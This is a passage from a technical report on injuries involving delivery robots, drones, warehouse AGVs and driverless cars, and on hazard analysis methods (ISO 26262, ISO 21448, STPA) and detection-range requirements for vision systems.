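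Estonian rules require the operator to notify the emergency services if someone is hurt and the operator can recognise this, for example through a camera. The second condition is a weak point, because the injured people were inside the bus, where a robot's cameras were unlikely to show them.

Aaviksoo also pointed out that the robots had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). A person who used the crossing ten times a day and failed once in 4,000 attempts would still walk out in front of traffic about once every 13 months. One event can't establish a rate, though, and choosing the junction where a crash happened makes the robots look worse than they are elsewhere. Starship's explanation depends on darkness, but the total includes daytime crossings, so the number of crossings made after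 dark with the billboard lit would be more useful. Starship routed its robots away from the junction during its investigation, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

### Injury claims in the United States

Two American claims that drew attention in 2026 concern direct contact with a robot. No court has ruled on either.

Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing Starship over an incident on 22 September 2023, when she was 73. Her complaint alleges that a robot crossed in front of her, then reversed without warning as she walked behind it, hit her lower leg and knocked her down, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*. The university police report describes the robot driving away and then reversing a second time, and the officer recorded a cut on her arm, according to KYMA's *Arizona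 woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The complaint also alleges a spinal fracture, diagnosed later. Starship disputes liability. Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene* reports that the company's lawyers argue Perez contributed to her injuries and that some of her health problems predated the incident. It gives the date of the first hearing as February 2027.

The complaint also names an unidentified remote operator, who allegedly either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards. If the operator was steering, the robot's software may have had little to do with the collision, and investigators need to know what the operator could see behind the robot. If the software was in control, they need to know whether it checked the space behind the robot. The video Starship gave the police may not settle this without the control log. Arizona law requires that an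 agent actively monitor such a machine and be able to take control of it. The plaintiff may cite Aaviksoo's remark that constant monitoring is not feasible, although he was speaking three years later about the worldwide fleet.

A 32-year-old man says an Avride robot making an Uber Eats delivery cut in front of his bicycle in Jersey City, New Jersey, on 22 October 2025. He says he went over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to 이 (2026), in *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절*, a Korean newspaper report that draws on NBC and NJ.com. Bystanders reportedly used their legs to stop the robot from continuing its delivery. Avride acknowledged that an incident had occurred but declined to discuss details because of the legal process. As of July 2026, the man planned to sue but had not yet done so, according to Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*.

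According to the Korean report, Avride promises on its website that ultrasonic sensors stop the robot at once when something unexpected appears and that it never collides with people. Stopping can keep the robot from hitting someone, but a cyclist can still hit a robot that has stopped in the way. A bicycle at 20 km/h covers 3 metres, a typical range for an ultrasonic sensor, in about half a second. To avoid a crash, the robot has to detect the cyclist much earlier, with its cameras or lidar, and stay out of the bicycle's path.

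### Blocked ramps and broken glass

A robot can also harm someone without touching them. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. The traffic lights changed while she was still in the road, she wrote in a CityLab essay, *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*. The university paused the robots' trials.

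The robot created the danger by stopping, which was its safe state. A stationary robot 55 cm wide on a pavement 1.4 metres wide leaves 85 cm, but accessibility rules in the United States generally require a clear width of 36 inches (91 cm) for a wheelchair. An assessor who counts only collisions would not record this hazard. A better requirement would forbid stopping on kerb ramps or where the remaining width is too small, and the perception system would have to recognise ramps and measure that width.

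Delivery robots can also crash into glass. In March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago and scattered fragments over the pavement, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an AI-written summary, lists a similar crash in Valence and no injuries. It attributes the crashes to navigation failures but does not identify a sensor. Clean glass is hard for cameras and lidar to detect because a camera mostly records what is behind the pane and much of the laser light passes through it. An ultrasonic sensor can detect a pane that the others miss because glass reflects sound.

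### Drones that fall or hit obstacles

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs about 35 kg, as much as a Starship robot. In December 2024, two of them crashed within minutes of each other during tests in rain at Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reported in May 2025, citing NTSB records, that rain had caused false readings from the lidar that measures the drones' height above the ground. The flight software registered the drones as having landed and cut power to the motors while they were roughly 60 metres up.

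A recent software update had made the MK30's lidar more prone to false readings in rain, and a design decision made those readings dangerous. Amazon's earlier model had switches on its legs that confirmed contact with the ground, but the MK30 did not. Amazon disputed the suggestion that the switches would have prevented the crashes. Whether or not they would have, a command to stop the motors is safe on the ground but catastrophic in the air, so it should not depend on only one kind of measurement.

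A 35 kg drone that falls 60 metres gains up to 20,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 400 times that of the pavement robot at full speed. Nobody was hurt in Oregon, because the drones were over a test site.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the boom of the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. Medics treated one person for smoke inhalation. The first public accounts did not identify a failed sensor or software step. Planners can route drones away from known obstacles, and a drone's own sensors can detect a crane's boom in time to avoid it. An old map won't show a crane that arrived that morning, so onboard detection matters most, but neither method prevented the crashes. Any warning from the first crash also failed to keep the second drone off the route. Amazon soon resumed flights with extra visual inspections of the area for moving obstructions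 such as cranes. Like Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads, these inspections do not change the machine's own abilities.

### Why nobody can compute an injury rate

Calculating an injury rate requires a complete count of injuries and a matching measure of use. For delivery robots and drones, the rules that determine the count vary by machine and place.

| Machine | Duty to report | What the count can miss |
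|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot, Estonia | Operator notifies emergency services if someone is hurt and the operator can recognise it | Injuries out of the robot's view |
| Pavement robot, United States | No national duty like the one for cars; states and cities set their own rules | Anything that does not lead to a police report, a lawsuit or a video |
| Delivery drone, United States | Operator notifies the NTSB of a death, a serious injury, or substantial damage to a drone with an airworthiness approval | Minor injuries and near misses |
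| Automated car, United States | Company reports crashes above set thresholds to NHTSA | Minor incidents below the thresholds |

NHTSA's reporting order does not cover pavement robots because the agency regulates motor vehicles, which federal law defines as vehicles made mainly for public roads. Records were already lacking in 2017, when Starship's manager told Delfi that the company had no worldwide catalogue of collisions between its robots and cars. According to Rus.Delfi's *Автомобиль наехал на пешеходном переходе на робота-курьера. Кто виноват?*, a robot counts as a vehicle in some Estonian cases and as a pedestrian in others. The Machine Record, a public register, documents some robot incidents, but its entry on Tallinn relies only on press reports.

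Counts of injuries from delivery robots vary by source, as the Tallinn case shows. Days after the collision, an official at the Transport Administration said that its accident database held no delivery-robot crashes with injuries, but that some incidents may never have reached the police. That same week, TLT put the number of injured at up to nine. Starship says its robots have travelled a total of 24 million km in seven countries. Dividing the two counts by that distance gives either zero or 0.375 injuries per million km. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk, because the first omits a crash that was on the news and the second omits any injuries in the other six countries, including the one Perez alleges.

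Distance is also a poor measure of use for these machines. A robot travels mostly on pavements, where the main danger is a fall, but the danger from traffic grows with the number of roads it crosses. A drone's risk depends on how many people are beneath its route. Comparing car injury rates per million miles already requires careful matching of roads and conditions, and comparing them with a pavement robot's rate would set walking-pace travel among pedestrians against driving in traffic. An operator could instead publish injuries per thousand crossings, split by day and night, from logs it already holds.

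## How warehouse robots injure people

Employers in the United States must report every death, hospital admission, amputation or lost eye at work to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). This makes serious injuries from warehouse robots easier to study than those from delivery robots. People get hurt in four main ways: a vehicle hits them or pins them against something, a load comes down on them, a robot arm moves into them, or they strain their bodies keeping up with a machine.

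Most of the vehicles in the cases below are automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which are driverless forklifts and carts that follow set routes. AGVs commonly detect people with laser scanners, without a trained model. The cases are still relevant to robots with cameras because the forks, loads and narrow aisles are the same.

### Vehicles that hit or pin people

On 12 June 2021, a man was working on an automated guided vehicle (AGV) when a second one approached and broke his leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. An OSHA report with the same date and injury, republished in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*, places the accident in Grandview, Missouri, and describes the first vehicle as stalled.

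Better vision might have prevented this. The forks of a typical AGV stick out about a metre from its body, so when it drives forks first, its sensors have to detect a leg beyond the tips. Neither account has information on which sensors the second vehicle had or whether they worked. If the same software directed both vehicles, it could have closed the area when the first one stalled and kept it closed until the man had finished, whatever the second vehicle's sensors detected.

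Even a slow vehicle can kill someone by pinning them against a solid object. A two-tonne AGV moving at 1 metre per second has 1,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 20 times as much as a Starship delivery robot at full speed, and its motor may keep pushing after contact. At a Kraft warehouse in Granite City, Illinois, an employee who oversaw the AGVs died pinned between one of them and a metal rack, according to MHL News' *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise*. In 2017 a temporary worker in Georgia climbed down from a truck he was driving and was pinned between it and an AGV, injuring his pelvis and abdomen (RecallCheck's *Ricoh Logistics Corporation* reprints the report).

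*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 23 accidents with mobile robots in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. The 27 resulting injuries were mainly fractures of the legs and feet. NIST, the US standards and measurement institute, cites published accounts of accidents in which the onboard sensors of automated guided vehicles did not detect nearby workers.

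### Loads, forks and racks

On 24 May 2019 an employee was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle (AGV). The AGV had previously been unable to use the area where she was working, but someone had changed its software to treat that area as free. It set down a pallet of tile there and pinned her against another pallet. A colleague pressed the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. She went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*.

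A sensor that detected people where the pallet was about to go could have prevented the injury, provided the pallet on the forks did not block its view. But the excluded area had protected her without any vision until someone edited it. The edit allowed the vehicle to operate where people worked, so the change needed the same safety review as a new installation. The broken emergency stop was a separate functional safety problem.

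In December 2015 a 45-year-old dock coordinator died under the forks of a driverless forklift at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) gives a preliminary account. The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm when its safety sensors detected an obstacle, and it started again as soon as the obstacle was gone. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the alarm. Investigators believe that the man reached under the raised forks to remove a strip, probably bending or kneeling outside the sensors' field. Once he removed it, the forks came down and crushed him.

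A sensor covering the space under the forks could have saved him, but so could a simpler design that required a manual restart after every obstacle. The forklift's software let it move when the sensor field was empty, much as the Zoox robotaxi moved off after losing track of a fallen scooter rider. The manual required workers to press the emergency stop first, which kept the vehicle from moving until someone reset it. The department recommended training and spot checks to enforce that rule. A manual restart would also have protected a worker who forgot the rule or was in a hurry.

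Warehouse robots can also injure people who are far away from them. On 12 December 2020 a turret truck, a forklift for narrow aisles, hit the upright of a rack at 5 mph (8 km/h) while switching from manual to automated operation. The rack collapsed and crushed a worker 200 feet (61 metres) away, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases*. To prevent this, the truck needed to detect the rack, or the site needed racks that could survive a slow collision. Detecting people around the truck could not have helped, because the worker was too far away.

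### Robot arms

Sanders and colleagues found 54 accidents with stationary robots, more than with mobile ones. The 54 accidents caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* reports that about three quarters of the claims involved robot arms that shared a workspace with people. Three quarters of the injuries were in manufacturing, though, so these figures are a poor guide to how often arms injure people in warehouses.

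A robot arm that picks goods can be dangerous even if it recognises them very well, because its vision models may not detect people. The models that guide Amazon's Sparrow recognise products, and a model trained to find a box in a bin can't be expected to detect the hand of someone clearing a jam. Factories have traditionally kept people away from arms with fences and with gates that cut the power when they open. If a designer removes the fence, something else has to detect people, and the system that finds the goods won't do that unless its makers design and test it to.

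### What warehouse sensors miss

Several common warehouse hazards are hard for sensors to detect. The evidence for some comes from accident reports, and for others from geometry and physics.

**Overhanging loads and raised forks.** The usual protection on an AGV is a safety laser scanner, which measures distance in a thin horizontal plane, often about 20 cm above the floor. If a vehicle is designed to stop 10 cm short of a person's legs but its load sticks out 30 cm in front of it at chest height, the load reaches the person's chest while the vehicle still has 20 cm to travel. A person under raised forks can also be outside the sensor field, as the man killed in Washington probably was.

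Robots can fail to detect people who are kneeling or lying down. An outstretched arm on the floor is about 10 cm thick, so a scanner that sweeps 20 cm above the floor misses it. A camera can capture the arm, but the vision model may not recognise a person in that position. The Washington victim was probably bending or kneeling, although his location mattered more than his posture.

Shiny stretch wrap can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, which then receives no echo, or bounce it off a second surface and give a wrong distance. The documented harm in Washington arose instead because the sensors correctly detected loose but harmless plastic, and the frequent alarms brought workers close to the machine to remove it.

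**Transparent and black objects** return little of a laser's light, so a depth camera, which measures distance at each point of its image, can leave a hole where a black bin or a worker's dark trousers should be. If the software treats the hole as free space, the robot may drive into the bin or the worker. None of the warehouse accidents described above had this cause, but a delivery robot in Chicago failed to respond to a glass bus shelter and broke it.

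Racks at aisle ends hide people until they step out. A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second that needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared takes 1.9 metres to stop. If someone steps out 1.5 metres ahead, it hits them at 1.1 metres per second, even if it detects them immediately. At 1 metre per second it stops in 0.6 metres. The remedy is to slow vehicles at aisle ends or put sensors on the racks, because a better detector on the vehicle still cannot detect people hidden behind stock.

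### Strain and the pace of work

The dispute over injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses is mostly about strain injuries. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones in an April 2025 study in *ILR Review*. They drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

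*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), from Greenwood's university, George Mason, defines severe injuries as those that cause employees to miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead to lighter duties but not to missed work. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially large during busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale.

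The robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, which helps explain the fall in severe injuries. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported targets two or three times as high as at conventional sites. A worker who picks 300 items an hour instead of 100 makes 3,000 reaches in a ten-hour shift instead of 1,000. The posts are unverified, but OSHA had already raised a similar concern in 2015, when it warned a robotic Amazon warehouse in New Jersey about repeated bending and exertion and about standing for shifts of up to 10 hours, according to Carrier Management (2020).

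Robots reduce severe injuries by 40% and increase non-severe injuries by 77%, so the total rises if a conventional site has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. A site with 100 of each would go from 200 injuries to 237.

Other comparisons of Amazon's sites give different answers, partly because they count different injuries. The news organisation Reveal analysed internal records and found higher injury rates at sites with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found a similar result for 2019, according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the company's internal data in a letter to its chief executive, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots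 en sus depósitos* (2026). Amazon says that injury rates in 2022 were lower at its robotic sites, and GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient* gives its figures.

| Comparison | Period | Injuries counted | Robotic sites against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | 2016–2019 | Those causing missed work | 40% fewer |
| Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran | 2016–2019 | Those not causing missed work | 77% more |
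| Reveal | Four years of records | "Serious" injuries | 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | "Serious" injuries | More than 54% higher |
| Sanders's letter, citing Amazon data | Not stated | Not stated | 28% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable injuries | 15% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | Those causing missed work | 18% lower |

Reveal's "serious" injuries include those that led only to restricted duties, according to Slashdot's *Serious Injuries At Amazon Fulfillment Centers Topped 14,000*, so many of them would count as non-severe in the *ILR Review* study. That may not explain the whole difference between the two findings. A 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones would produce a 50% increase overall only if conventional sites had more than three non-severe injuries for every severe one.

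In response to reporting on the study in October 2026, Amazon said that its company-wide rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid, fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025, and that its rate of injuries causing missed work fell by 70%. These figures do not separate robotic sites from conventional ones, so they can't refute the study. The 2022 figures do separate them, but a simple comparison does not account for differences in the age of the buildings, the goods or the jobs. Amazon also says its critics use old data, according to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*. The age of the data does limit the study's relevance to today's warehouses, but it does not undermine the findings for the years the study covers.

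None of these comparisons measures perception failures. The study classifies injuries by their consequences, so a foot run over by a robot and a fall from a ladder both count as severe if the worker misses work. Its data also predate Proteus, a robot that moves among staff. A drop in severe injuries does not show that the robots detect people well, and a robot with perfect vision could still set a pace that strains a worker's shoulder. Amazon reports that strains and sprains from repetitive motion, awkward postures or heavy lifting make up more than half of its recordable injuries.

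### What accident statistics cannot show

OSHA's injury codes describe the event and the equipment, but not what the robot detected. The 2021 accident has the code for a person struck by rolling equipment "other than powered vehicle", although an AGV is a powered vehicle. The 2017 accident in Georgia has the code for a person caught between a rolling powered vehicle and another object. Both records list the source of injury under a general category for handling machinery.

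The cases also fall under different industry codes. The 2021 accident appears under plastics manufacturing, and the Washington death happened at a bottled-water manufacturer, so a search limited to the warehousing industry would miss both.

Researchers therefore search reports for keywords, which gives unreliable results. RecallCheck's *JOHN DEERE COMPANY* includes a 2018 report from a site in Illinois where employees were driving "automated guided vehicles". OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a worker crushed by a robot arm in 2024, but also one who died of natural causes. A search can also miss a report whose writer called the robot a cart. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US workplace safety research institute NIOSH, notes that a standard classification of robot-related injuries would help investigators find cases.

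Sanders and colleagues found 23 mobile-robot accidents, or about three a year across the country. Such accidents may be rare, many may be missing from the count, or both. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of hours that people spent near the robots. To decide whether a perception failure caused any one accident, an investigator would need the robot's log, the area its sensors covered at that moment and its software version.

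## Working out the hazards and what the vision system must achieve

Developers can find many of these failures before release by following five steps in order. They write down the operating conditions, list the hazardous events that could happen under those conditions, rate each event, search for triggering conditions, and turn the results into measurable requirements. These steps can be applied, for example, to a driverless car that detects pedestrians with its cameras and brakes for them on city streets with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit.

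### Writing down the operating conditions

The description must cover everything that affects what the sensors receive or how the machine moves, such as speed, light, rain, fog, the road surface, and the people and animals likely to be there. Each entry needs a number or a checkable fact. "Daylight" could mean that the sun is above the horizon or that the light exceeds a certain level, and the two differ on a dark winter afternoon.

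A developer can also exclude conditions that the perception system can't handle. Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. in October 2026. When asked why the cars could not run later, Elon Musk said the main problem was pets that are hard to see at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But a fixed closing time doesn't limit driving in the dark consistently, because the sun sets in Austin at about 8:30 p.m. in June and 5:30 p.m. in December. Closing at 11 p.m. therefore allows two and a half hours of driving after sunset in summer and five and a half in winter.

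### Listing and rating hazardous events

A hazardous event combines something dangerous the machine could do with a situation in which that could happen. For the example car, one event is failing to brake for a pedestrian while driving at 40 mph. Another is braking hard when the road ahead is clear and a motorcycle is close behind.

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event in three ways. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the situation arises, and controllability is how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm.

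| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
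| 4 | | High probability | |

The three classes determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same answer as long as none of them is 0. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), meaning ordinary quality control is enough.

Failing to brake for a pedestrian at 40 mph is S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. If the driver is attentive, a developer might argue for C2, which lowers it to ASIL C. Braking for no reason in front of a following motorcycle might be S3, E3 and C2, which is ASIL B. Because a one-class change alters the ASIL, an assessor should ask for the reasoning behind each class, especially when a lower rating depends on the driver being alert.

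An ASIL determines how rigorously developers must guard against faults. It does not set a detection rate, so a computer built to ASIL D can still run a model that misses one pedestrian in ten. Warehouse robots fall under other standards, such as ISO 13849-1, under which developers rate severity, frequency of exposure and the chance of avoiding harm in a similar way.

### Parts rated as irrelevant to safety

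Developers often leave QM parts out of further safety analysis. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that this is a mistake for parts that use trained models.

Their example is a driver assistance feature that allows hands-free driving only on motorways. A perception module detects whether the car is on one. If it mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, the car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something. Under ISO 26262 they rated this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 6 and makes it QM (quality management). They also reasoned that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

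ISO 21448 has no exposure class. If severity and controllability are both above 0, the developer must assess the remaining risk, however rare the situation. A rare event rated S2 for severity and C2 for controllability therefore needs more work under ISO 21448 but not under ISO 26262.

The argument is sound, but the example is weaker evidence than it looks. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that the remaining risk was too high. The QM rating would also have risen to ASIL A if exposure had been rated E3 or controllability C3. There is a case for C3, because a driver who believes the car has checked the road may be slow to take the wheel.

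### Searching for triggering conditions

After developers rate the events, ISO 21448 requires them to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They then look for weaknesses in the specification or the system, called insufficiencies, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this sequence, which ends with developers deciding whether the function can be safe without further changes.

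The search for hazards works best when it starts from both the vision system's known weaknesses and its operating conditions. An engineer who knows that the detector is weak on dark clothing can ask where that would matter, perhaps on an unlit street. Another engineer can start from a listed operating condition, such as wet roads at night, and ask which step of the vision system it would impair. The detector might, for example, mistake the reflection of a headlight for a vehicle.

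The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them. The unknown unsafe scenarios are the dangerous group, and much of the work is finding them. One method is to combine conditions with behaviours systematically, as *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) does with 21 driving behaviours. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, or about 1.2 million across the 21 behaviours, so developers have to choose the conditions that are hardest for each behaviour.

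*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes another method, in which software generates layouts of obstacles, runs a navigation system through them in simulation and records any layout that makes the system break a safety limit. Engineers can replay each record to study the exact layout that caused the problem. The layouts are described as positions on a grid, which works well for a narrow passage but poorly for glare or a dirty lens.

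Entries in the list can also be too broad to use. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how a driving model coped with sensor noise in six scenarios and found that a single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four. The average error also hid differences in severity, because two kinds of disturbance can push a car equally far off its path on average while one causes more of the worst failures. It can also be unclear which of the two standards covers a cause. Possenti and colleagues note that a sensor whose calibration has drifted with age may belong under either, so one team needs to take responsibility for it.

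### Analysing who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with control. Analysts draw a diagram of everything that gives commands, including software, drivers and remote staff, with the information each one receives. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the command to brake, there are four possibilities:

- The car does not brake when a pedestrian is ahead.
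- It brakes for nothing with a motorcycle behind.
- It brakes too late, as Uber's car did in Tempe.
- It releases the brakes too soon, as Cruise's car did with a woman underneath.

For each one, analysts look for causes anywhere in the diagram and write a rule to prevent it.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). No one was hurt. Waymo had finished a software update in November 2025 to fix an earlier problem with school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

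A better detector would have helped only if it had removed the car's need to ask the agent, or if the car had given its own cameras priority over the agent's answer. STPA would point to a rule that the car must stay stopped while it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers. It would also lead analysts to ask what the agent could see.

The three methods overlap, but each finds something in the pedestrian example that the others are likely to miss.

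| Method | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 hazard analysis | A camera that freezes and keeps sending its last image of an empty road | Glare in a camera that works |
| ISO 21448 search | Low sun, dark clothing, a person pushing a bicycle | The frozen camera, which is a fault and outside its scope |
| STPA | A braking delay added to suppress false alarms, or a remote agent's wrong answer | How often the model misses people in dark clothing |

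STPA also gives no rating of its own, and its results depend on the diagram. If the analysts leave out the remote agent, for example, they will not find the agent's mistakes. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) consider the two ISO standards insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 without the broader safety case that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 add.

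### From a hazard to a detection range

The hazard "the car does not brake in time for a pedestrian" becomes a requirement once we know how far the car travels before it stops. At speed v, with delay t and braking a, the distance is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 40 mph, v is 17.9 metres per second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 8.9 metres before the brakes act and 26.6 metres while braking, or about 36 metres in all. The car must detect the pedestrian at least 36 metres ahead, plus a margin for the gap it should leave and for the distance between the camera and the front bumper. The calculation for a warehouse scanner's protective zone also starts by adding the distance travelled during the delay to the braking distance.

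To avoid braking for false detections, many trackers wait for several images before they accept a new object. If a tracker needs three more images after the first detection, the delay depends on how many images the software processes each second, which may be fewer than the camera takes.

| Case at 40 mph | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Dry road, no wait for confirmation | 36 m |
| Dry road, three confirming images at 30 per second | 37 m |
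| Dry road, three confirming images at 10 per second | 41 m |
| Wet road (braking at 4 m/s²), three confirming images at 10 per second | 54 m |

Rain increases the distance a car needs to stop and can reduce the distance at which its cameras detect people. Testing a requirement only on dry roads misses both effects.

The vision system must also watch an area wider than the lane. A car travelling at 40 mph reaches a point 36 metres ahead in 2 seconds if it doesn't brake, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time. The car has to decide to brake while the person is still 2.8 metres from its path, perhaps on the pavement. For someone running at 3 metres per second, the distance is 6 metres.

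The vision system must also keep track of a pedestrian after detecting them at the right range. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which *Apollo*, an open-source driving system, detected a pedestrian, lost them for a few images, planned a new path as if they were not there and detected them again too late to stop. The requirement therefore needs a limit on consecutive missed detections, and the tracker must remember a pedestrian for longer than that limit.

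The detection requirement should also be set per approach to a pedestrian rather than per image. If a detector misses 1% of images and the misses are spread over many approaches, the tracker can fill the gaps. If the detector instead misses every image in one approach out of a hundred, the car never detects the pedestrian on that approach.

A usable requirement might read: "On dry or wet roads at up to 40 mph, the system confirms any pedestrian within 6 metres of the car's path before the car is 49 metres away, and then misses them in no more than two consecutive images." Engineers would also specify the light levels, the shortest person covered and the share of approaches that must succeed, and would test separately whether the model meets the requirement.

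### Crossing a road

A delivery robot crossing a road has to detect traffic much farther away than a car has to detect a pedestrian, because the robot is slow. At 1.6 metres per second, it takes 7.5 seconds to cross a 12-metre road. A bus at 50 km/h covers about 104 metres in that time. If the robot is 0.7 metres long and needs half a second to decide, the time rises to 8.4 seconds and the bus covers 117 metres. At 60 km/h, the bus would cover 141 metres.

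The requirement also has to cover judging speed at that range, because a camera may detect a bus without being able to tell whether it is moving. If an approaching bus 104 metres away is 24 pixels wide in the image, it is still less than 26 pixels wide half a second later.

If the sensors can't meet the requirement, the developer can change the route. At a crossing with an island in the middle, the robot crosses half the distance at a time and needs a clear view of only 52 metres for each half. The operator can also forbid crossings where parked cars or a bend shorten the view. Relying on the bus to brake is a poor substitute, because the passengers who fell in Tallinn were hurt when their bus braked.

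### What the sensors cannot see

A longer detection range does not help when a person is hidden until the last moment. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with no one inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in daylight on a dry road. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

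The car was within the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car used appropriate caution there. NHTSA describes the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue. NHTSA had announced no outcome by 9 November 2026.

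Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this model starts when the person becomes visible, and argues that a careful driver would already have slowed down among children at drop-off time. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, pointed out that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt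 the child more. Riggs compares the car with typical drivers and Koopman compares it with careful ones, so both can be right.

Waymo's own figures support Koopman on the importance of speed. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253. For a car at 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225, so with the same braking it would have stopped before reaching her. This assumes that she would have emerged at the same distance from the car, and it relies on Waymo's impact speed, which the NTSB's preliminary findings do not include.

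A developer can calculate a safe speed in advance. Suppose a hidden child would have to cover a sideways distance s to reach the car's path, and runs at speed u. The car is safe if it can stop in time or if its front has already passed when the child arrives. Both cases are covered if

v ≤ 2a × (s/u − t)

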